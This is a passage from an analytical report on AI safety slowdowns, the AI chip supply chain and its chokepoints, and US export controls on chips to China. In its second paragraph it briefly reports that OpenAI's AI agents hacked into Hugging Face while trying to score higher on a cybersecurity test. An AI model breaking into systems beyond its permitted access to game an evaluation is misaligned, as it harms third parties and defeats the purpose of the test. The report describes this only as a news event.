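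The change is also what one would expect from a company that found its promise inconvenient and blamed the competition. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

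Pressure to slow down grew during the summer. OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The pause lasted two weeks (Kahn, 2026). In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (cited in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026). Amodei and several of Anthropic's co-founders signed it, and the company endorsed it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

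Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, welcomed such slowdowns as a first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". In a trust dilemma, a pause works mainly by giving competitors something to rely on, which an ad hoc pause does not do.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest round of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which he also says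 the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Amodei could extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. The small effect is not surprising, since other companies keep training while Anthropic waits. The estimate comes from a model of future AI progress, so it is much less certain than the length of the delay. It also measures only lost time, and the delay could still matter if it makes Anthropic's weights harder to steal.

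The forecasters want a much longer slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed set on racing anyway, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. This strategy is sensible in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma China would use the pause to catch up.

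Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". In remarks quoted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), he says that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that he believes it can be built safely. He wants the government to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Such a law would bind all American developers, so none would lose ground to the others by complying, but it would not bind Chinese developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

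Some critics doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa on the company's suggestion of a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI: "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down". An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai describes the proposal as part of a safety narrative that strengthens Anthropic's position in the market. Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after raising $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record. A reputation for caution may be worth more to such a company than six weeks of training, though new shareholders may not welcome a delay in its main product.

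The delay is evidence against the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer never slows down unless others do. But Anthropic may have judged that waiting six weeks would do it little harm, or that the benefits of better security would make up for the delay. Outsiders cannot know how much safety work it would have done without competitors, so the case does not show how much racing reduced that work. One company's decision also does not show what a government would do if it thought a rival was months away from superintelligence.

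The response of Anthropic's competitors may be more informative. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. A company gives up much less by supporting rules for everyone than by delaying its own next model while a rival's is on hold.

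## How are AI chips made, and where can the supply be cut?

A government that wants to slow a rival's AI development could try to cut the supply of chips at any step, from design to the electricity that runs the finished chips. Most cuts would achieve little because the rival would buy from someone else.

Analysts use the term "chokepoint" for a production step where supply can be cut effectively. A chokepoint has few suppliers, buyers have no good substitute, and a newcomer would need years to replace the suppliers. At least one government can also compel those suppliers to stop selling, but even a monopoly can't be used to cut supply if the government with power over it refuses to act.

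The supply chain for Nvidia's newest data-centre GPU, Rubin, has several chokepoints. Nvidia sells Rubin mainly in a rack called the Vera Rubin NVL72, which holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that the rack had shipped. Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter on sale, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

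### Design

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but owns no chip factories. Its Rubin GPU has two main pieces of silicon, called dies, each about 8 square centimetres. Together they contain 336 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating.

Nvidia's chips supplied 67 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Google's supplied 18 per cent and Amazon's 11 per cent, while China's Huawei had a small but growing share. These shares are by designer, and the designer often does not own the chips. Nvidia is hard to displace partly because programmers have spent almost twenty years writing AI software for its chips. Google and Amazon have shown that a rich company can design a good alternative. But the same Taiwanese manufacturer makes all three companies' chips, so switching from Nvidia to Google does not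 remove a buyer's main dependence, which is on that manufacturer.

Engineers can't arrange 336 billion transistors by hand, so they describe what a circuit should do and design software works out where to put the transistors and wires. The software then simulates the result to catch mistakes before manufacturing. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens have about three-quarters of the market for this software. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens is German but runs its design software business from the United States.

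*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares chip-design software with phone operating systems. When American restrictions cut Huawei off from Google's version of Android, Huawei built a replacement on open-source foundations. A company replacing advanced chip-design software has to start almost from scratch, and it needs models of the manufacturing process that draw on decades of industrial experience. The US government has already tested its power over this step by stopping sales of the software to China for several weeks in 2025.

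### Printing the circuits

A chip factory prints circuits on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, in roughly the way a darkroom prints photographs. A machine shines light through or off a patterned plate onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating, and chemicals remove either the exposed or the unexposed parts. Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. Manufacturers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest layers of a chip such as Rubin, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it.

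Inside an ASML machine, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70 per cent of it. After ten reflections,

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

or about 3 per cent, is left. With other losses, less than 1 per cent of the energy from the light source reaches the wafer, as CSIS notes. The machine therefore needs a very powerful source and almost perfect mirrors. Zeiss, a German company, makes the mirrors, another German company, Trumpf, makes the lasers, and an ASML subsidiary in California makes the light source. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive coatings. A rival would have to reproduce this whole group of suppliers as well as ASML's own work.

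Older machines that use deep ultraviolet light can partly substitute for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Their light has a longer wavelength, but a factory can build up a fine pattern from several coarser exposures. Each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of error. According to CSIS, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC used this method in 2022 to make more advanced chips than experts had thought possible. Huawei also reportedly has an EUV prototype under test and was aiming for volume manufacturing in 2027.

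Besides EUV machines, chipmakers use equipment that deposits materials, etches them away or looks for defects. The five big suppliers of chipmaking equipment are ASML, three American companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Japan's Tokyo Electron. American Action Forum reports that the United States accounted for 41 per cent of the value added in this industry in 2024, and Europe and Japan for 24 per cent each. Washington would therefore have great power over new factories even without Dutch cooperation, but a rival could turn to European and Japanese companies for some of the equipment that American ones stopped selling.

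### Fabrication

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Rubin's main dies with its "3-nanometre" process. The number refers to a generation of technology, not the size of any part of the chip, and newer generations have smaller numbers. Machines repeatedly add a layer of material, print a pattern and etch it, in more than a thousand steps that take three or four months.

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips that other companies design. In the second quarter of 2026 it had 72.5 per cent of the world foundry market by revenue, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9 per cent and SMIC third with 5.4 per cent. Counterpoint Research's *global semiconductor foundry market share* puts TSMC at 73 per cent. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, forecasts a 44 per cent share for 2026, but of a broader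 market that includes packaging companies and firms that make their own chips. All these figures understate TSMC's position in AI because they also cover chips for cars and televisions, whereas TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips.

This ability takes years to build, as well as money. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the factories and reach high volume. A customer choosing a chipmaker also has to design test chips for a particular factory's process and then work with its engineers to improve the results, which takes about five years in all. The history of the industry mostly supports Wei, although he has an interest in persuading customers that they cannot leave.

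Large AI chips are especially difficult because a single defect can ruin one. In a simple model, the share of dies without a defect is

e^(−A × D)

where A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. Suppose one factory has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and another has 0.3. For a phone chip of 1 square centimetre, the better factory gets 90 per cent good dies and the worse one 74 per cent, so both could probably stay in business. For a die of 8 square centimetres, the figures are 45 and 9 per cent. A wafer with room for 60 such dies would give the better factory 27 good ones and the worse factory five or six. Designers save some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts, so real results are better than this, but the gap between the factories remains large.

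TSMC's competitors matter less for AI than their newest products suggest. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, but these were a laptop processor and a phone processor. Samsung is still trying to raise the share of working chips from its 2-nanometre process, according to Counterpoint Research. Either company might eventually make large AI chips in volume, but not soon enough to replace TSMC in a crisis next year.

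### Memory

An AI chip is useful only if data reaches it fast enough. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), it has to read all the model weights active at that step. If these take up 100 gigabytes, memory that delivers 20,000 gigabytes a second lets the chip read them 200 times a second. With ordinary server memory, at perhaps 500 gigabytes a second, it could read them only five times a second and would be idle most of the time.

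High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this problem by stacking memory chips, connecting them with thousands of vertical wires and placing the stack beside the processor. A Rubin GPU has eight stacks, which hold 288 gigabytes in total. Only three companies make HBM to the standard Nvidia needs. In 2025 SK Hynix of South Korea sold more than half of the world's supply, and Samsung, also of South Korea, and Micron of the United States sold nearly all the rest.

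To make HBM, manufacturers must thin each memory chip until it is fragile, then bond a dozen or more without a fault, since one bad layer can spoil the stack. They must also convince Nvidia that the stacks will survive years of heat beside a GPU. Samsung, the world's largest memory company for most of the past three decades, took well over a year longer than SK Hynix to get Nvidia's approval for one generation of HBM, and a new entrant would probably take longer than Samsung did.

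### Packaging

The next step, advanced packaging, joins the GPU dies and the memory into one working unit. TSMC mounts them side by side on a base with extremely fine wiring, then mounts that base on a larger board called a substrate. TSMC calls its version of the process CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". It does most of this work for AI chips, and Zeng reports that it has raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month.

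Packaging used to be cheap and simple. It became difficult as packages grew, because their materials expand by different amounts when heated. A mistake at this stage also wastes finished GPU dies and memory. According to Wallstreetcn's transcript of TSMC's October earnings call (2026), Wei said the company was mass-producing packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print at once, and that he thought nobody else could do so yet.

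There are some alternatives for packaging. SemiMedia reports that ASE and SPIL, two Taiwanese packaging brands in the same group, have taken overflow orders for AI chips. Intel has its own method, and Wei said he would welcome the help. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, makes almost all of the insulating film inside the substrates.

### Servers and electricity

Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and other mostly Taiwanese manufacturers assemble the packaged chips into servers and racks, adding cooling pipes and connecting the GPUs with fast cables. Foxconn estimates that it has about 40 per cent of the AI server market. The work is demanding, but many firms can do it well, with factories in several countries, and a customer could switch between them in months.

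A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs uses more electricity than a hundred American homes. A site with 100,000 of these GPUs needs nearly 1,400 racks and about 300 megawatts, a sizeable part of a power station's output. Its developer needs a grid connection or generators, along with transformers, backup power and cooling equipment. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines, and buyers can wait years for one. But developers can use the grid, smaller engines, or solar panels with batteries instead, and China makes plenty of power equipment itself.

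### Which steps are chokepoints?

The table applies the four conditions to each step from the point of view of a government trying to deny AI compute to a rival. The replacement times are rough judgements of how long a determined state that already has an electronics industry would need.

| Step | Main suppliers | Substitutes | Time to replace | Who could compel the suppliers | Chokepoint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
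| Chip design | Nvidia (67% of AI compute), Google, Amazon | Weaker chips from other designers | Several years | United States | Yes |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens (about 75%) | Poor for the newest chips | Many years | United States | Yes |
| EUV machines | ASML (100%) | Older machines, at higher cost | Many years | Netherlands, with American influence | Yes |
| Fabrication | TSMC (72.5% of all foundry revenue) | Samsung and Intel, in part | Five years or more | Taiwan and the United States | Yes |
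| HBM | SK Hynix (over half), Samsung, Micron | Much slower memory | Several years | South Korea and the United States | Yes, if they act together |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (most AI chips), ASE, Intel | Simpler packages | Two to four years | Taiwan and the United States | Partly |
| Server assembly | Foxconn (about 40%), Quanta, Wistron | Many | Months | No single government | No |
| Powered data centre | Many utilities and equipment makers | Many | One to five years | Mostly the host government | No |

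Washington appears in most rows because its export rules can apply to the many foreign factories that use American equipment and software. It has less power where an ally must also act. ASML, for example, meets the first three conditions more clearly than any other supplier, but the Dutch government issues its export licences. The United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. American Action Forum says that American controls have usually been stricter than those of allies, which has let foreign companies supply what American companies could not.

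### What limits output in 2026?

A chokepoint is a step where someone could cut the supply, whereas a bottleneck is a step that is limiting production now. If the world has enough wafers for 100 chips, enough memory for 90 and enough packaging for 80, it can make only 80 chips. Packaging is the bottleneck, so another wafer factory would not increase output, and a government that cut wafer supplies by 10 per cent would not reduce it at first.

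Several steps in chip production are short of capacity at the same time in 2026. Wei told investors in July that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". SemiMedia cites a Counterpoint forecast that the industry's advanced packaging capacity would double in 2026, so the shortage has persisted despite very fast expansion. Advanced wafers are also scarce. According to TrendForce, customers had booked all of TSMC's capacity for its 3-nanometre process and the generation before it, even though Zeng puts the company's target for 3-nanometre production alone at 165,000 wafers a month.

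Prices and profits are the best evidence of the memory shortage. On the July call, Wei said he was jealous of a memory company's gross margin of 86 per cent, while TSMC's was 67.7 per cent. Kwon (2026), of the Korean outlet iNews24, reported that Samsung's third-quarter operating profit was 783 per cent higher than a year earlier. That figure covers the whole company, including phones and televisions, but a rise of that size is hard to explain without a severe shortage of memory. HBM makes the shortage worse for buyers of ordinary memory because it uses far more factory capacity per gigabyte.

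Electricity limits how many chips can run rather than how many factories can make. TSMC has sent its own teams to inspect American data centres and their power supplies. In October Wei said that the teams' reports were good and that the big cloud companies were well prepared. But an analyst on the same call listed power, HBM, substrate materials and packaging as possible constraints, along with a shortage of lasers for networking. For now, TSMC's comments suggest that chip production is a tighter limit than power for its largest customers, though smaller developers may struggle more to find a site.

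Nobody knows exactly how large the shortage is, because customers who fear missing out tend to ask for more than they need. Wei said he believed what each of them told him, but "all the truth together is not a truth". The richest buyers can also reserve supplies far ahead. Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Smaller chip designers in any country cannot use the capacity Nvidia has reserved.

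### How quickly would a cut take effect?

Chips already in data centres keep working when deliveries stop. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and expects the total to double every year. If deliveries stop today, it will still have 100 units after t years instead of the expected 100 × 2ᵗ. The table compares this halt with a sudden loss of half the installed chips, after which deliveries continue as planned.

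| Time | Original plan | Deliveries stop | Half the chips lost, deliveries continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 6 months | 141 | 100 | 91 |
| 1 year | 200 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 years | 400 | 100 | 350 |

For the first seven months, losing half the chips does more damage than the halt. After that the halt does more, and the difference grows quickly. A halt is therefore a poor way to stop something a rival is about to do, such as finish a training run already under way, but a much better way to keep the rival from training models several times larger in two years.

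Doubling every year is a cautious assumption. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October was $107.6 billion, 110 per cent more than a year before, and newer chips usually do more calculations per dollar. If installed compute doubled every six months instead, a one-year halt would leave a country with only a quarter of the compute it had planned. If a tenth of the chips failed or were retired each year, the country in the first example would have 90 units after a year, or 45 per cent of its plan rather than 50 per cent.

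Cutting supply at an earlier step of production takes longer to have an effect. A ban on finished servers takes effect as soon as the last shipment arrives. If a factory stops starting new wafers, it can still produce chips for several months from the wafers already in production. A ban on new EUV machines takes longer still because the customer's existing machines continue to run, although they will slowly become less reliable if ASML's engineers stop servicing them. Stockpiles lengthen the delay in every case.

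The effect of a supply cut also depends on who else loses supplies. Suppose one country has ten times as much compute as another, and normal deliveries would double its compute each year. If a disaster stops deliveries to both, the ratio stays at ten to one for as long as their chips last. If deliveries stop only for the weaker country, the ratio is twenty to one after a year and forty to one after two. Export controls are an attempt to cut off only the weaker country, while a war over Taiwan could come closer to cutting off both.

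### Have new factories spread the risk?

Governments in the United States, Japan and Europe have spent heavily to bring chipmaking home, and TSMC has responded with plants in all three places. The largest project is in Arizona, where TSMC in July added $100 billion to its plans for chip factories and advanced packaging plants, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei gave no firm schedule for the extra money and said it would depend on the market.

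TSMC's first Arizona factory began production in late 2024, more than four years after the company announced it, and uses a process one generation older than Rubin's. According to Wallstreetcn's transcript, workers have finished building the second Arizona factory and are installing its machines. 3-nanometre production is now due there in the third quarter of 2027, and a 3-nanometre factory in Japan should follow in 2028. TSMC's existing Japanese plant makes less advanced chips, such as image sensors, and its German one is for car and industrial chips, so neither adds much to the supply of AI chips.

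TSMC is expanding faster in Taiwan than everywhere else combined. It plans to build 13 advanced chip and packaging factories there over the next few years and five or six abroad, so about 70 per cent of the new factories will be in Taiwan, although this count ignores differences in size. TSMC also introduces its newest technology in Taiwan first. It already makes 2-nanometre chips in volume in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, so the 3-nanometre chips it plans to make in Arizona will not be its most advanced when production starts there. It plans to start volume production of the generation after 2-nanometre in 2028.

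Higher costs abroad are a smaller obstacle than they once seemed. TSMC expects its overseas factories to reduce its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and by three or four in later years, which it can afford with a margin of about 66 per cent. Time is a bigger constraint than cost. Arizona also needs enough packaging capacity, because its chips will still depend on Asia if the wafers have to be sent there for packaging.

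Other companies may do more to spread the risk. Intel already makes its newest laptop processors in Arizona, and Micron and SK Hynix are building memory plants in the United States. TSMC is also considering sites in Texas and has discussed using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, on condition that TSMC runs the plant. These projects could make the supply of AI chips noticeably less concentrated by the end of the decade, but in December 2026 anyone buying Rubin GPUs in large numbers still depends on Taiwan.

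## How do US export controls on chips work, and how well?

Export controls require a government licence before goods, software or technology can go to certain buyers or places. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most powerful AI chips, and the machines that make such chips, out of China. BIS, the agency that runs the controls, has revised them repeatedly, usually to close a gap that buyers had found but sometimes to let more chips through.

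### When does a sale need a licence?

Whether US export controls restrict a sale depends on the product, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. An ordinary office server can be sold to most buyers in China but not to a weapons laboratory, while an advanced AI chip needs a licence for any buyer there.

The exporter applies to BIS, which consults other departments. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant has an exceptional reason, while under "case-by-case review" the applicant has a real chance of approval.

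American rules also apply to chips that never enter the United States, such as a GPU that TSMC makes in Taiwan and another Taiwanese company builds into a server for a customer in Malaysia. Under the foreign direct product rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can control goods made abroad if certain American technology, software or machines helped to produce them. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines and design software, so nearly every advanced chip falls under the rule. A foreign company that ignores it could lose supplies it cannot replace. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024) extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment.

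Other rules depend on the buyer. Exporters need a licence to sell most American goods to companies on the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) Entity List, such as Huawei. A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary with a different name. BIS wrote a rule in 2025 to cover such affiliates, but *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2025) suspended it that November, during a trade truce with China.

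### How BIS measures a chip

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure it adopted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it does twice as many operations, so its TPP is the same.

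Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fall just outside the limits. The 2022 rule covered chips with processing power equivalent to a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections but similar processing power. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test, which brought both chips under control, and added a lower TPP threshold of 2,400 for some chips. Nvidia then produced the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370.

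The H20 also exposed a weakness in TPP. It had only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, but its memory was faster, at 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for serving users, which depends heavily on memory speed. BIS now limits memory speed as well as TPP when it decides which chips can go to China.

### How the rules have changed

The October 2022 controls covered exports to China itself, so a Chinese company could still take delivery in another country. The October 2023 revision addressed this by requiring a licence worldwide for exports to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, according to the trade-law summary *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

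In January 2025 the departing Biden administration went much further with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). This "diffusion rule" set up a worldwide licensing system that favoured close allies and capped sales to most other countries. It also controlled the weights of some closed models. After protests from industry and American partners, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026).

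In January 2026 the administration opened a legal route to China for some powerful chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, qualifies for this review, but the later B200 does not because its TPP is about 36,000.

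The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. China can receive at most half as many of a given chip as have been shipped for use in the United States, so if American customers have received a million H200s, China can have up to 500,000. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. Chips from Taiwan therefore pass through the United States on their way to China and are subject to a 25 per cent tariff on entry, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

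The decision to drop the diffusion rule had meanwhile confused exporters. The rule had absorbed the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad, and exporters asked whether that requirement still applied to the most powerful chips. A year later, on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

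A further rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights.

### Renting chips abroad

Before the interim final rule on remote access, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the new rule is meant to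 bring remote access into line with controls on physical shipments. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

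The limit is only about 330 of the newer B200s, and it will cover fewer chips with each generation unless BIS raises it.

A cluster of 760 H100s, each sustaining 400 trillion calculations a second, would need more than six years for a training run of 6 × 10²⁵ calculations, the size of the example at the start of this report. The threshold therefore allows ordinary business use and smaller models, but not frontier training. The rule also counts "linked" data centres together if their operators network them to work as one, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of ten such sites.

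Separate sites can still each run a copy of a finished model, because the copies do not need to communicate. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may move training back to China and run their models overseas. That would be difficult, because training needs the largest clusters and China is short of good chips.

Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. This could be a serious gap, because the same GPUs can run a recommendation system or train a language model, and an outside inspector would struggle to tell the difference. Another gap is that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point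 out in *No Red Flags*.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, but some companies have reportedly reacted already. Nanos and colleagues, who work at SemiAnalysis, cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended loans. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. Some of that business may return once companies have their licences.

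### Smuggling

Smugglers buy chips for delivery to a country with looser rules and then send them on to China. Nanos and colleagues estimate that China has received restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That is roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips if each needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling.

Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of Taiwanese servers that China reports importing is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap may be innocent, because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. But the Malaysian and Indonesian figures imply an average price of $350,000 to $450,000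 per server, which is harder to explain innocently because it is about what a server with eight advanced GPUs costs.

Nanos and colleagues estimate that the suspicious trade was at least about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that would buy 27,500 servers with 220,000 GPUs, which would need about 0.3 gigawatts. Public trade data for 2026 therefore account for about a fifth of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest must come from earlier years or other routes, such as re-exports from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe are the largest source. For those routes, they rely on private data that SemiAnalysis sells. Smuggling is very likely large, but the estimated total could be wrong by a wide margin.

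American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. At the prices above, $12 billion would buy about 240,000 GPUs. Nobody has shown publicly how many of the chips left South-East Asia.

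If the chips stayed there and Chinese companies rented them, the deals may have been legal at the time. The November rule makes several claims about the legal status of such earlier deals, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. This uncertainty makes it hard to say how much compute reached Chinese developers illegally and how much reached them through a gap in the law.

BIS cannot inspect every data centre in Asia, so the November rule pressures other governments. Stan reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or Entity List designations.

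### Stockpiles and chipmaking machines

Buyers who expect a control can stock up before it starts. Huawei did this by ordering chips from TSMC through intermediaries, so TSMC did not know who the real customer was. The think tank CSIS reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million AI dies this way. BIS responded with a rule requiring chip factories to presume that certain advanced designs are restricted AI chips unless they have good evidence otherwise. The November 2026 rule narrows the ways to overcome that presumption.

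Dies are of little use without high-bandwidth memory, and BIS restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. Huawei can keep making chips for a time from a stockpile of both, but the stockpile also makes the company's own output hard to judge, because its new chips may contain old Taiwanese dies and Korean memory.

Controls on chipmaking machines are slower to take effect than controls on chips but may last longer. Since 2022 the United States has barred Chinese factories that make advanced chips from getting American equipment or help from American engineers. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell China an EUV machine. But Chinese factories bought many older machines, the kind SMIC uses for its advanced chips, before Dutch and Japanese restrictions tightened. The restrictions also depend partly on what a factory makes, so a factory can buy a machine to make ordinary car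 chips and later use it to make AI chips.

An imported chip adds only its own computing power to China's total, whereas an imported chipmaking machine can help make thousands of chips a year. Equipment controls are therefore more valuable than chip controls if China has to rely on its own factories, but they are also the controls for which the United States most needs its allies.

### Nvidia's legal sales to China

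By late 2026, American rules were no longer the main obstacle to H200 sales to China. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting to enter mainland China. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If the Hong Kong figure is right, those chips have nearly 800 times the processing power that the remote-access rule lets a data centre provide to Chinese companies without a licence.

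On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. That was about 2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter, so the company loses little by stopping. Kress did not give a reason for the halt or say whether it was permanent.

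The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s reportedly in stock in Hong Kong. At $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for only 80,000, so unless the estimate is too high, most of those chips must be counted in other quarters' sales or not yet be counted as sales.

Beijing's refusal would be enough to explain the halt, but Nvidia was also under pressure in Washington over chips that had reached China. On the same day, its board set up a committee to oversee national security policy and export compliance, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's board forms export oversight panel after scrutiny over China chip sales* (2026). Bonifacic's *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (2026) adds that Nvidia's trade compliance team will report to the committee. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the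 board's chair, Harvey Jones, saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace".

Stricter checks at Nvidia could matter as much as a new rule, because Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips and knows who its largest customers are. But the directors who now supervise compliance also answer to shareholders who want sales. The halt could also be temporary, because Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, as chief executive on 23 November.

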